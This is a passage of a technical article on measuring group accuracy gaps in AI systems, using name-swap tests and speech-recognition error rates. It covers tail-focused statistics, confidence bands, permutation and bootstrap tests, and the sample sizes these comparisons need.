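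A system may not need training examples from every group. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained BERT on medical notes with American names, addresses and other personal details. BERT found 99% of these details in American notes, but only 75% to 83% when they were typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. When the training notes covered every language background except the one being tested, it found at least 98% for each of those five. Training on varied details seems to help a model handle unfamiliar ones. These figures include addresses and telephone numbers, so the effect on names alone could be larger or smaller.

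### How names get their group labels

Mansfield and colleagues assigned a name to a racial group if more than 75% of the people with that name reported belonging to it, so up to a quarter of them can belong to other groups. A high threshold gives clearer labels but leaves fewer names. Only 21 names in the mortgage data qualified as Black. Xiao and colleagues used a looser rule, under which the main group had to lead by more than 10%.

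Other researchers use software to guess a person's group from their name. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of such guesses with the groups people reported for themselves, in which the tools' error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%. The tools misidentified Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African people 55% to 75% of the time, but White, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time.

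Language models have outperformed some of these methods. In Dasanaike (2026), *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the reported race of 83.8% of a sample of Florida voters from their full names and locations. The standard method, which uses surnames and local census data, was correct for 68.2%. For Black voters, the figures were 81.7% for Gemini and 48.8% for the standard method.

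High accuracy can also result from skipping hard cases. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the North Carolina voters, and 89.3% of its labels were correct. An older tool correctly labelled 90.0% of the voters Claude labelled.

Label errors usually make two groups' curves look more alike. Suppose a share e₁ of the names labelled A really belong to B, and a share e₂ of the names labelled B really belong to A. If the mislabelled names are typical of their true groups, each measured ECDF is a mixture of the two true ones, and at every accuracy

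measured gap = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true gap

If the error shares are 10% and 30%, the measured gap is 60% of the true gap. Both distances between the curves shrink by the same factor.

Pipal and colleagues measured a similar effect with voters' party registration. Labels from every tool they tested understated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters, by 36% to 65%. Missing labels can instead make a gap look larger. Haiku often gave no label for older Black voters, and its labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3 years. A name-swap test that drops names without a clear label could understate or overstate the gap between groups.

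### Names and the people who have them

Gautam and colleagues object to using names as stand-ins for people's identities. A name's meaning varies between countries and periods, many names say little about race or gender, and the resulting errors are worst for people whom researchers already count inaccurately. They consider it unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people's identities from names alone.

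The best defense of a name-swap test is that it measures how a system handles names. If a system finds Emily in 97% of sentences and Lakisha in 70%, that result is true whatever the race of any particular Lakisha. Gautam and colleagues draw a similar distinction and accept studies of what models associate with names. They object when a researcher moves from "the system misses these names" to "the system fails this group of people".

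Inferring the accuracy gap between groups of people from the gap between name lists requires more information, because most people in a group may have names that aren't on its list. Suppose 10% of a group have distinctive names with an accuracy of 0.60, and the other 90% have names that are common in every group, with an accuracy of 0.95. Accuracy is 0.35 lower for the distinctive names than for the common ones, but the group's average over people is 0.915, only 0.035 lower. A gap between name lists can therefore greatly overstate the gap between people, though the failure is just as serious for those with distinctive names.

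Testing the names of real people who have reported their own race avoids the problem. Mansfield and colleagues did this with the full names of members of the US Congress. Amazon's system missed the names of Asian and Pacific Islander members in 23.0% of trials and those of members in the "White/Other" category in 12.1%. Google's system missed them in 12.1% and 6.7% of trials, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant, but the Asian and Pacific Islander group had only 16 members, and politicians' names aren't a random sample of the names in any group.

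## Error distributions among real speakers and users

Studies of speech recognition compare recordings of real people because a tester can't swap the voice in a recording and keep everything else the same, as they can with a name in a sentence. The speakers may also use different words and microphones, which makes it harder to find the cause of a gap in accuracy, but the errors are ones that actual speakers encounter.

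The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

A WER of 0.35 means about one error for every three words. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 1.

### Two sets of interviews

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 42 White and 73 Black speakers through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups' snippets on length and the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 snippets per group, 19.8 hours in all. They scored the systems' transcripts of these snippets against transcripts made by human experts.

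The average WER was 0.19 for White speakers and 0.35 for Black speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 0.15 and 0.27, and Apple's did worst, at 0.23 and 0.45. Black men had a higher average than Black women (0.41 against 0.30), while White men and women were closer (0.21 and 0.17). These figures are now out of date because companies update their systems continually.

Differences in wording don't explain the gap. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of short phrases in which a White and a Black speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same words. On these phrases, error rates were still 1.5 to 2.3 times as high for Black speakers as for White speakers, depending on the system. The remaining possible causes are pronunciation, rhythm and differences between the recordings.

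### From twice the errors to 14 times the failures

The study also plotted the share of snippets with a WER above each value, so a higher curve is worse. The WER was above 0.5, which the researchers suggest as the limit for a usable transcript, for 1.6% of snippets from White speakers and 23% of snippets from Black speakers. The share for Black speakers is 14 times as high, although their average WER is less than twice as high.

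Both ratios come from the same two curves. The averages include every snippet, and most snippets in both groups have moderate error rates. The ratio at 0.5 uses only the far end of the curves, where the White speakers' share is close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio.

The ratio changes with the threshold. Only the 0.5 row in this table is measured. The other rows are rough estimates from normal curves fitted to each group's average and its share above 0.5.

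| WER above | White speakers' snippets | Black speakers' snippets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 60% | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 7.3% | 40% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 23% | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.23% | 11% | 48 |

Counting successes instead of failures changes the ratio again. At 0.5, 98.4% of the White speakers' snippets and 77% of the Black speakers' snippets were usable, a ratio of only 1.3. The difference, about 21 percentage points, is the same either way, so it is safer to quote.

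The difference in averages accounts for part of the tail ratio. If the fitted curve for White speakers moved to an average of 0.35 without changing shape, 15% of it would lie above 0.5. The measured share for Black speakers is 23%, so their error rates are probably also more spread out. Real error rates don't follow normal curves closely, but Koenecke and colleagues published their data, so anyone can repeat this check with the measured rates.

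### Snippets and speakers

The 23% is a share of snippets, not of people, and the average Black speaker contributed 29 snippets. About 490 of the Black speakers' snippets were above the threshold. They could all have come from 17 speakers whom the systems never transcribed usably, or they could be spread over all 73, with the systems failing on about a quarter of each speaker's snippets. The systems would be unusable for some speakers in the first case and annoying for all of them in the second. Only about 34 of the White speakers' snippets were above the threshold, and those could all have come from one speaker.

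Calculating a WER for each speaker would settle this. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend always averaging by speaker first, partly because recordings of one person aren't independent of each other.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tests eight systems on speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder that impairs control of the muscles used for speaking. Error rates for individual utterances clustered around two levels, so a speaker's average can be far from the error rate on most of that person's recordings.

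### Variation inside a group

The interviews came from five places, and the results for Black speakers differed widely between them:

| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 White | 0.18 | |
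| Humboldt, California | 25 White | 0.15 | |

Dialect density is the number of African American Vernacular English features per word. A 13-word sentence with five features has a dialect density of 5/13, or 0.38. A linguist counted the features in 50 snippets from each of the first three sites.

The systems did almost as well for Black speakers in Rochester as for White speakers in Sacramento. The overall average of 0.35 therefore describes Rochester poorly, and the curve for Black speakers is a mixture of three quite different curves. Dialect seems to matter more than the racial label, since error rates rise with dialect density.

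Princeville is weak evidence for this. Its interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, so the site with the highest dialect density also had the oldest equipment. Koenecke and colleagues doubt that this affected their main results. The comparison between Washington and Rochester avoids the problem because researchers recorded both sets digitally in 2016. But 13 people are too few to represent a city, and Koenecke and colleagues don't treat them as representative.

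### Later comparisons of speakers

All the White speakers in the 2020 study were Californians and all the Black speakers lived in the East, so region could explain part of the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by using recordings of 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. The recordings were made under the same conditions, and everyone said words from one list inside the phrase "write ___ today".

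The 2022 versions of four commercial systems had an average word error rate (WER) of 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama community and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The gap between the first two groups was 10 percentage points each for Apple and Google, 2 for Amazon and zero for IBM.

With only four speakers per group, one person whose error rate was 20 points above the others' could produce the whole 5-point gap between African American and Caucasian American speakers. The study supports the view that the gap isn't only regional, but a cumulative curve for each group would have only four steps, too few to show much about the tail of the distribution.

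Newer systems make far fewer errors, but a gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available systems on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of spoken commands from people in the US who reported their own ethnicity. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine, but in Whisper-large-v3 the difference from White speakers was small (10.25% against 9.42%) and could be due to chance.

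The same test shows that ratios alone are a poor measure of progress. Wav2Vec2-large, the oldest design, had a WER of 41.6% for Black speakers, 1.58 times that of the best-served group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers, so the ratio rose to 3.03 even though the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to less than 6. Ginjala and colleagues advise reporting both the error rates and the ratio.

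They also describe Fair-Speech as a set of identical sentences that everyone read aloud, but according to Herron and colleagues, the speakers weren't reading. If the wording varied among speakers, that could explain part of the gap.

Short commands are easier to recognize than conversation, so these figures aren't directly comparable to those from the 2020 interviews. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports error rates of 28.5% to 56.4% for five open systems on conversational African American English. These rates are well above the systems' rates on their own benchmarks, but several of the systems are small or old.

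### Percentiles for individual speakers

Published error distributions with speakers as the items are still uncommon. Katkov and Liotta (2026), in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, provide one for the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on three collections of English recordings:

| | Common Voice (volunteers) | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) |
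|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 9,139 | 1,949 | 260 |
| Mean WER | 7.9% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Median | 6.4% | 4.5% | 10.8% |
| 90th percentile | 15.3% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| 99th percentile | 31.6% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| Share above 10% | 25.5% | 4.8% | 63.8% |
| Share above 15% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| Share above 20% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Whisper has its highest average WER on the parliamentary speeches but its highest 99th-percentile WER on the volunteers. The two curves cross near a WER of 15%, which one speaker in ten exceeds in both collections. Someone choosing where to improve the system would therefore pick a different collection depending on which measure they used.

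The table has no demographic groups, so it can't show whether groups of people differ in the same way. Common Voice identifies accounts, which may not correspond exactly to people. The 99th percentile for VoxPopuli depends on two or three speakers.

Speakers with high error rates on one model can also have high error rates on another. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) covers systems that recognize words from video of a speaker's face. Across 106 speakers, the share of characters the system got wrong ranged from 1.0% to 52.2%, and the mean was twice the median. Nine of the ten hardest speakers for one model were among the ten hardest for another.

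Most of the high error rates came from 26 professional speakers, who averaged 31.3%, compared with 6.2% for the 80 ordinary speakers. Part of that difference comes from the task. With the same kind of script and matched wording, the professionals' rates were only 8.5 to 10.5 points higher, and spontaneous speech added another 12.7 points.

### Faces, films and reviews

In the gaze study discussed earlier, Akgül and colleagues report both the Wasserstein and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for every pair of groups. The two distances can rank systems in opposite orders. For faces labelled Afro-American and Asian in the GazeCapture dataset, the Wasserstein distance was 4.253 degrees for MCGaze and 2.133 degrees for PureGaze, so MCGaze looks about twice as uneven. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.059 for MCGaze and 0.107 for PureGaze, which makes PureGaze look nearly twice as uneven.

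MCGaze's errors average around 40 degrees, more than twice PureGaze's. When errors are that large and spread out, a small vertical gap between two curves can extend over many degrees and add up to a large area. Each recording session also has roughly 1,700 frames, so the curves don't show how many people get poor results, as with the snippets.

The contrast between group and individual differences is sharper in recommender systems. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' film recommendations for 620 people, divided into 12 groups by gender, age and occupation. Each person's score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the top ten recommendations matched films that person went on to like. The Gini index of these scores is 0 if they are all equal and approaches 1 if one person has nearly all of the total. For GLM-4-9B, it was 0.130 between the groups'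 averages and 0.705 between individuals.

Some of that contrast arises because averages over many people vary less than individual scores, so even randomly chosen groups would look fairly equal. About 62% of users also received no matching film, which alone puts the individual Gini index at 0.62 or more. With so many scores of zero, the worst tenth of almost any large group would average zero, so the share of users who score zero would be a more useful summary.

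No measure of fairness between individuals reliably ranked the models in the same order as the group measures. The individual measures also gave conflicting rankings. Of eight combinations of model and prompt, one with GLM-4-9B was the fairest by the Gini index and the least fair by the standard deviation, while one with Llama-3.1-8B was the reverse. The Llama combination had the lowest average score of the eight, and scores that are nearly all close to zero have a small standard deviation.

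The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) tests, among other things, whether a model can judge how positive a review is when it has never seen the reviewer's writing. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. On Yelp reviews, a BERT model was right 71.5% of the time on average and 56.0% of the time for that reviewer.

The benchmark's designers also calculated what the low percentile would be by chance if every reviewer were equally easy, and got 60.1%. Each reviewer had 25 test reviews, so 56% is 14 right answers and 60% is 15. Chance alone would therefore produce most of the gap between the average and the low percentile.

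### Should extreme speakers count?

A tail analysis identifies the people for whom a system works worst. Herron and colleagues argue that it can make sense to leave such people out. If a group has few speakers and the system recognises one of them far less accurately than the rest, the cause may be specific to that person and unrelated to the group. In their example, 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women in a test set happen to have Parkinson's disease, which can make speech harder to recognise. A tester who didn't know this might conclude that the system is biased against men.

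One analysis of Fair-Speech, which has 593 speakers, excluded everyone whose WER was more than three standard deviations above the mean (a z-score above 3). Some speakers had an average WER above 1, which the analysis attributed to anomalies of those speakers rather than the system's general behaviour.

Their argument is sound if the aim is to estimate how a typical member of a group fares. But the rule is poor for a tail analysis because it removes people for having high error rates, which guarantees a shorter tail. It can even reverse a conclusion. If the items in the earlier 20-name test were speakers, both groups would average 0.90, and two of group B's speakers would have an accuracy of 0.18. Those two would be 4.2 standard deviations below the mean of all 40 speakers. Removing them would raise B's average to 0.98 and make B appear to be the better-served group.

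The same two speakers are no more than 3.0 standard deviations from the mean when compared only with group B, so the rule keeps them. In a group of ten or fewer, nobody can be more than three standard deviations from the group's own mean, however inaccurate the system is for them. A rule applied within groups therefore can't protect very small groups, which are the main reason for having the rule.

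A WER above 1 also isn't good evidence of an anomalous speaker. Wrong and missing words can't outnumber the words spoken, so the system must have added words that nobody said. Ginjala and colleagues observed this kind of failure in Whisper-large-v3, which sometimes transcribed Indian-accented speech as a repeating phrase such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of".

Some evidence suggests that speakers with high error rates have problems in common. Katkov and Liotta fine-tuned Whisper on recordings from the hardest tenth of Common Voice speakers. One add-on trained on all these speakers together cut the medium model's WER by 6.7 percentage points, while a separate add-on for each speaker cut it by 5.1. If each speaker's problems were unique, the separate add-ons should have done better. However, the shared add-on was trained on more recordings, which could also explain its larger improvement.

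### Telling a bad recording from a failing system

The strongest reason for removing a speaker is a faulty recording, but a faulty recording and a real recognition failure can produce the same WER. Running other systems on the same audio can show that a recording is usable, but not that it is faulty. On 511 Indian-accented recordings, Whisper-large-v3 added words equal to 9.62% of the words spoken. Five systems built around language models each added less than 3.1% on the same recordings, so the audio was good enough and the problem was with Whisper.

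A recording that every speech recognition system transcribes badly is not necessarily defective. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) compared four systems on collections that included speech from people with dysarthria and aphasia. Atypical speech tended to have high error rates and little disagreement between systems.

A tester can separate the two explanations with a few checks:

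1. Compare the audio with the reference transcript, in case someone attached the wrong file.
2. Ask people who know the speaker's dialect to transcribe the recording without seeing the reference. If they can do it, the recording contains enough information.
3. Record the speaker again on equipment that works well for others, and record another person on the original equipment.

Suppose the speaker's original WER was 0.60. If the speaker gets 0.57 on the new equipment and the other person gets 0.12 on the old, the system is failing on this speaker's voice. If the speaker gets 0.14 and the other person gets 0.55, the equipment is causing the errors. The third check is usually impossible with a public dataset, so the listeners' transcripts are the best evidence available.

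Even a real fault in a recording doesn't always justify removing it. Herron and colleagues also dropped recordings with too much background noise, while acknowledging that people of low socioeconomic status are more likely to have such recordings. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. A noise filter can therefore remove more people from one group than from another. Such a filter makes sense in a study of how voices affect recognition, but an estimate of what customers experience should include customers with cheap microphones.

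A study should at least fix its exclusion rule before calculating any error rates, then publish the curves with and without the excluded speakers. Koenecke and colleagues did something close to this. Human transcribers had marked unintelligible passages in 16% of the snippets from interviews with Black speakers and 11% of the snippets from interviews with White speakers. When the researchers removed snippets with questionable content, the results were nearly unchanged.

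### What recordings and name swaps can each show

Recordings of real people can show how many speakers a system fails, if the sample is representative. They can also reveal failures that nobody would think to put in a template, such as Whisper repeating phrases. A name-swap test can't do either, because the tester chooses both the names and the sentences.

Swapping the name in an item can show whether the name causes a difference in accuracy, because nothing else changes. Comparing recordings can't show cause as directly, because people's voices and microphones differ even when they say identical words.

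Lin and colleagues point out that a voice assistant may mistake a long pause for the end of a request and cut the speaker off. A test that uses complete stored recordings doesn't detect this, so that speaker can have an excellent WER and still be unable to use the product.

Synthetic speech could bring the two methods closer together. Herron and colleagues suggest generating pairs of recordings identical except for chosen features of the voice, the spoken equivalent of changing a name in a template. Such a test would cover only voices the software can imitate, and would be most likely to leave out people with unusual speech.

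## How many names or speakers a comparison needs

Mishra and colleagues used 217 million template sentences, enough to measure each name's accuracy on those templates very precisely. But most of their groups had only 15 names. That is the sample size for conclusions about a group's names in general, and it limits the ECDF for each of those groups to 15 steps, however many sentences contribute to each score.

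### A band around the whole curve

Another 15 names from the same group would have produced a different curve. A confidence band shows how different it might be. Suppose a tester draws n names at random from a large population of names. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the population's curve stays within this distance of the sample's curve at every accuracy:

half-width = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

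Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the underlying inequality in 1956, and Pascal Massart found its exact constant in 1990. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) also cuts the band off at 0 and 1, because a share can't lie outside that range.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(2/α) is 3.69. With 15 names, the half-width is √(3.69 / 30), or 0.35.

| Items in the group | Half-width at 95% | Example from earlier sections |
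|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.35 | Most groups in the 2020 name test |
| 20 | 0.30 | Black names in the first matched mortgage set |
| 73 | 0.16 | Black speakers in the 2020 interviews |
| 185 | 0.10 | |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | White names in the mortgage sets |
| 9,139 | 0.01 | Volunteers in Common Voice |

Halving the width takes four times as many items. A half-width of 0.10 takes 185 names and is still as large as the whole worst tenth of a group.

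*The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that such a band applies to the entire curve at once rather than to each point separately. A tester can therefore choose a threshold after seeing the plot and still read off a valid range for the share of names below it.

The band is wide at the low end. If none of the 15 names has an accuracy below 0.5, the band's upper limit for the share of the population below 0.5 is still 35%. If the tester chose that threshold in advance, the tester can use an exact 95% interval instead, which has an upper limit of 22%.

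An ECDF varies less from sample to sample near its ends than in the middle, so a band of constant width is wider than necessary in the tails. *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2023) proves a bound that narrows there. At the 10th percentile of accuracy, the bound is less than half as wide as at the median. The result does not specify some constants, so it is more useful as theory than as a formula for 15 names.

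### Samples that miss the tail

Suppose a system fails on 10% of a group's names. A name drawn at random has a 90% chance of being one the system gets right, so a test of 15 random names has a 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, chance of including none that fail.

With eight such groups, the chance of missing the tail in at least one is 84%. A tester needs 29 names per group to reduce the chance of a miss in a single group to below 5%, or 59 if the system fails on only 5% of the names.

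Finding one failing name is also much easier than estimating the share of names that fail. If two of 15 names have accuracy below 0.5, the observed share is 13%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the population share runs from 2% to 40%.

Percentiles have the same problem. The median of the population lies between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest of 15 accuracies with 96% confidence, which may be precise enough to be useful. Fifteen names can't provide a lower limit for the 10th percentile at that level of confidence, because even the lowest accuracy is above the population's 10th percentile in a fifth of samples. A two-sided 95% interval for the 10th percentile needs at least 36 names.

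### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with 15 names

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures how easily chance could produce the largest vertical gap observed between two ECDFs. If the groups don't differ, every way of dividing the 30 names into two sets of 15 is equally likely. The p-value is the share of these 155,117,520 divisions that give a gap at least as large as the observed one.

For two groups of 15 without tied scores, a gap of seven names (7/15, or 0.47) has a p-value of 0.075, and a gap of eight (0.53) has a p-value of 0.026. The gap must therefore be at least eight names to be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

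A difference in the tail has to be large to meet that requirement. The system could fail on seven of group B's 15 names and none of group A's, and the difference would still not be significant if the curves were closer together everywhere else.

The test is weak in the tails because it applies the same limit along the whole curve, and that limit has to be large enough to allow for random variation in the middle. With 15 names, a gap of 0.35 between a sample's curve and the population's is 2.7 standard errors at the median but 6.2 at the 5th percentile.

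A result can also be highly significant for the wrong reason. In the invented 20-name test, the p-value is below one in a million only because of the harmless gap near the top of the accuracy scale.

### Shuffling whole items

A permutation test can use whichever measure the tester cares about, such as the share of names below 0.5 or the mean of the worst tenth. The tester pools the names from both groups, assigns the group labels at random and recalculates the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. With B shuffles,

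p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

Comparing the share of names below a threshold chosen in advance gives a p-value of 0.042 when five of 15 names fail in one group and none fail in the other. This is more sensitive than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which needed eight failing names, but it still detects a difference only when at least a third of the group's names fail.

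Changing the statistical test cannot make up for having too few names. If two of 30 names fail, splitting the names at random into two equal groups puts both failures in the same group 48% of the time. Chance alone would produce a tail gap at least as large as the one in the 20-name test about as often (p = 0.49).

By a rough calculation, a better target is about 80 names per group. With that many, a test comparing the shares of names below the threshold has an 80% chance of a significant result if the system fails on 10% of one group's names and none of the other's. If the second group also has some failing names, the test needs more names per group.

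The shuffle has to move whole items. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain why with an invented study of cat food. A company serves two recipes for 28 days and records 56 meals. A standard test that treats the meals as independent gives a p-value of 0.09, which might make the company somewhat confident that one recipe is better. But only seven cats took part, and meals eaten by the same cat aren't independent evidence about cats in general. Shuffling separate sentences in a name test makes the same mistake, because it treats sentences that share a name as independent evidence about names in general.

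In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) applied whole-item shuffling to speech. They used software to generate 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Each voice read the same 120 texts in several styles, and two commercial speech models answered a question about each text.

OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 was right 93.8% of the time for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. For Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, the gap was 4.8 points. Each model gave 2,880 answers per accent, but to only six voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi therefore tested the gaps by reassigning whole voices to groups 10,000 times, and both gaps had p-values below 0.001.

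They also checked the test on simulated data with no real difference between groups, where answers from the same speaker resembled each other. It gave a false alarm 5.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The main weakness is that a single program produced all 24 voices. The test can show that the models handle these sets of voices differently, but not whether the cause is the accents or the way that program imitates them.

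### Thirty-five speakers per group

Herron and colleagues calculate how many speakers a comparison of average word error rates needs:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the tester wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation between speakers. The value z₁ depends on the significance level, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap of that size. For a gap of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.15, 95% confidence and 80% power, they get about 35 speakers per group. That figure matches a two-sided test, with z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. The one-sided test they describe would need 28.

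The number of speakers needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 141 speakers per group, and a gap of 0.02 takes nearly 900. With four speakers per group, as in the Pacific Northwest study, a comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.30 or more, if speakers varied as much as Herron and colleagues assume. These figures are for comparing averages, and a study of the lower tail needs more speakers because only a few of them will be in it.

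More recordings per speaker can't make up the difference. If each of n speakers makes m recordings, the variance of the group average is

σ²(between speakers) / n + σ²(within speakers) / (n × m)

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. For example, if accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 between speakers and 0.30 between recordings of the same speaker, the standard error of the group average is 0.056 with ten speakers and ten recordings each. A hundred times as many recordings per speaker would reduce it only to 0.048, while doubling the number of speakers would reduce it to 0.040.

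Requiring a minimum group size conflicts with the advice to use finer demographic groups, as Herron and colleagues acknowledge. The 593 speakers in Fair-Speech would be enough for 16 groups of 35 if they divided evenly, but combining two genders, three age bands and three ethnic groups would make 18 groups. Herron and colleagues suggest merging some of the smallest groups into an "other" category, which makes a test possible but hides the differences between the people in it.

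### Names and templates both vary

The tester's choice of templates is a second source of variation in a name-swap test. Psychologists have long dealt with this problem in experiments where many people respond to the same list of words. Herbert Clark described it in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Edmund Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at a task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds significantly better performance on the verbs.

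Both results can be repeatable with the same words, even though both experimenters are wrong about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people doesn't help, because it only measures the difference between those particular words more precisely. Similarly, adding sentences to a name test only measures the difference between those particular names more precisely.

"Fixed effect" in Clark's title means that the analysis treats the chosen words as if any others would have given the same result. A random effect would change with a new sample. According to Barr and colleagues, analyses before Clark treated only the participants as a sample, and his paper pushed the field towards demanding evidence that results hold beyond the particular words tested. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that ignoring variation among either participants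 or words could raise the false-positive rate to at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

Language models can perform very differently on wordings that a person would consider equivalent. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 15 words. It was right in 61.2% of 500 trials with one phrasing and 88.6% with another. The usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4 percentage points, but it covers only the random choice of lists. A tester who used only one phrasing would not have known that another would change the result by 27 points.

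### Resampling names and templates together

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. The simple version draws individual trials, which gives badly misleading results here. For a test that puts each of R names into each of C templates once, Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, provides formulas that reduce to

true variance of the average = σ²(names) / R + σ²(templates) / C + σ²(noise) / (R × C)

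simple bootstrap ≈ (σ²(names) + σ²(templates) + σ²(noise)) / (R × C)

The simple bootstrap divides the variation between names by the number of trials, when it should divide by the number of names. With 15 names, 120 templates, and standard deviations of 0.15 for names, 0.10 for templates and 0.30 for noise, the true standard error of the group average is 0.040. The simple bootstrap gives 0.008, so its confidence interval would be about five times too narrow.

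Owen recommends drawing names and templates separately, then keeping every trial that pairs a drawn name with a drawn template. The counts multiply, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains for participants and words, so if a name is drawn twice and a template three times, their trial counts six times. In the example above, this method gives a standard error of 0.042, which is slightly too large. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap can exist for data of this kind, but a slightly wide interval does little harm.

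To compare two groups, a tester would draw names from each group separately but use the same draw of templates for both. A template that is hard for every name then affects both groups equally, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference between their averages. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two sources of variation, so a tester could also resample speakers, microphones and texts together.

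The bootstrap can miss the tail of the distribution because it only redraws names already on the list. If none of the 15 names has an accuracy below 0.5, no resampled list will contain one that does, and the bootstrap interval for the share below 0.5 will run from 0 to 0. The exact interval, which has an upper limit of 22%, is the right choice in that case.

Another way to compare averages is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the gap between groups while allowing names and templates to vary at random. Barr and colleagues show that such models can produce very high false-positive rates if they allow overall scores to vary but not the effect under study. Every template in a name-swap test is used with names from both groups, so the model should also allow the gap between groups to vary by template.

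Recent evaluations of language models use the same approach. *DEPART* (2026) covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It lets the effect of splitting words into more tokens differ between models, because opposing effects would partly cancel out in a single shared estimate.

The usual mixed-effects model also assumes that name effects are normally distributed. A group with high accuracy on 18 names and very low accuracy on two doesn't fit that assumption, so the model is better suited to the averages than to the tail.

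### Eight groups make 28 comparisons

Eight groups form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. With six systems, as in the 2020 study, there are 168 possible tests. If no group differed from any other, about eight tests on average would still be significant at the 0.05 level, and a tester who reported only those would appear to have found eight biases.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It is expensive with 15 names per group:

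| Number of tests | Required p-value | Gap needed in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8 of 15 names |
| 28 | 0.0018 | 11 of 15 names |
| 168 | 0.0003 | 12 of 15 names |

Holm's method is never stricter than the Bonferroni correction and is often less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/168, the next smallest with 0.05/167 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

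A permutation test can do better still, because the 168 tests overlap. The tester repeatedly shuffles the names among all eight groups, keeping each name's results from the six systems together, and after each shuffle records the largest gap between any two groups on any system. A gap in the original data is significant if it exceeds the largest gap in 95% of the shuffles. The tester can divide each gap by its typical size under shuffling to put different systems on the same scale.

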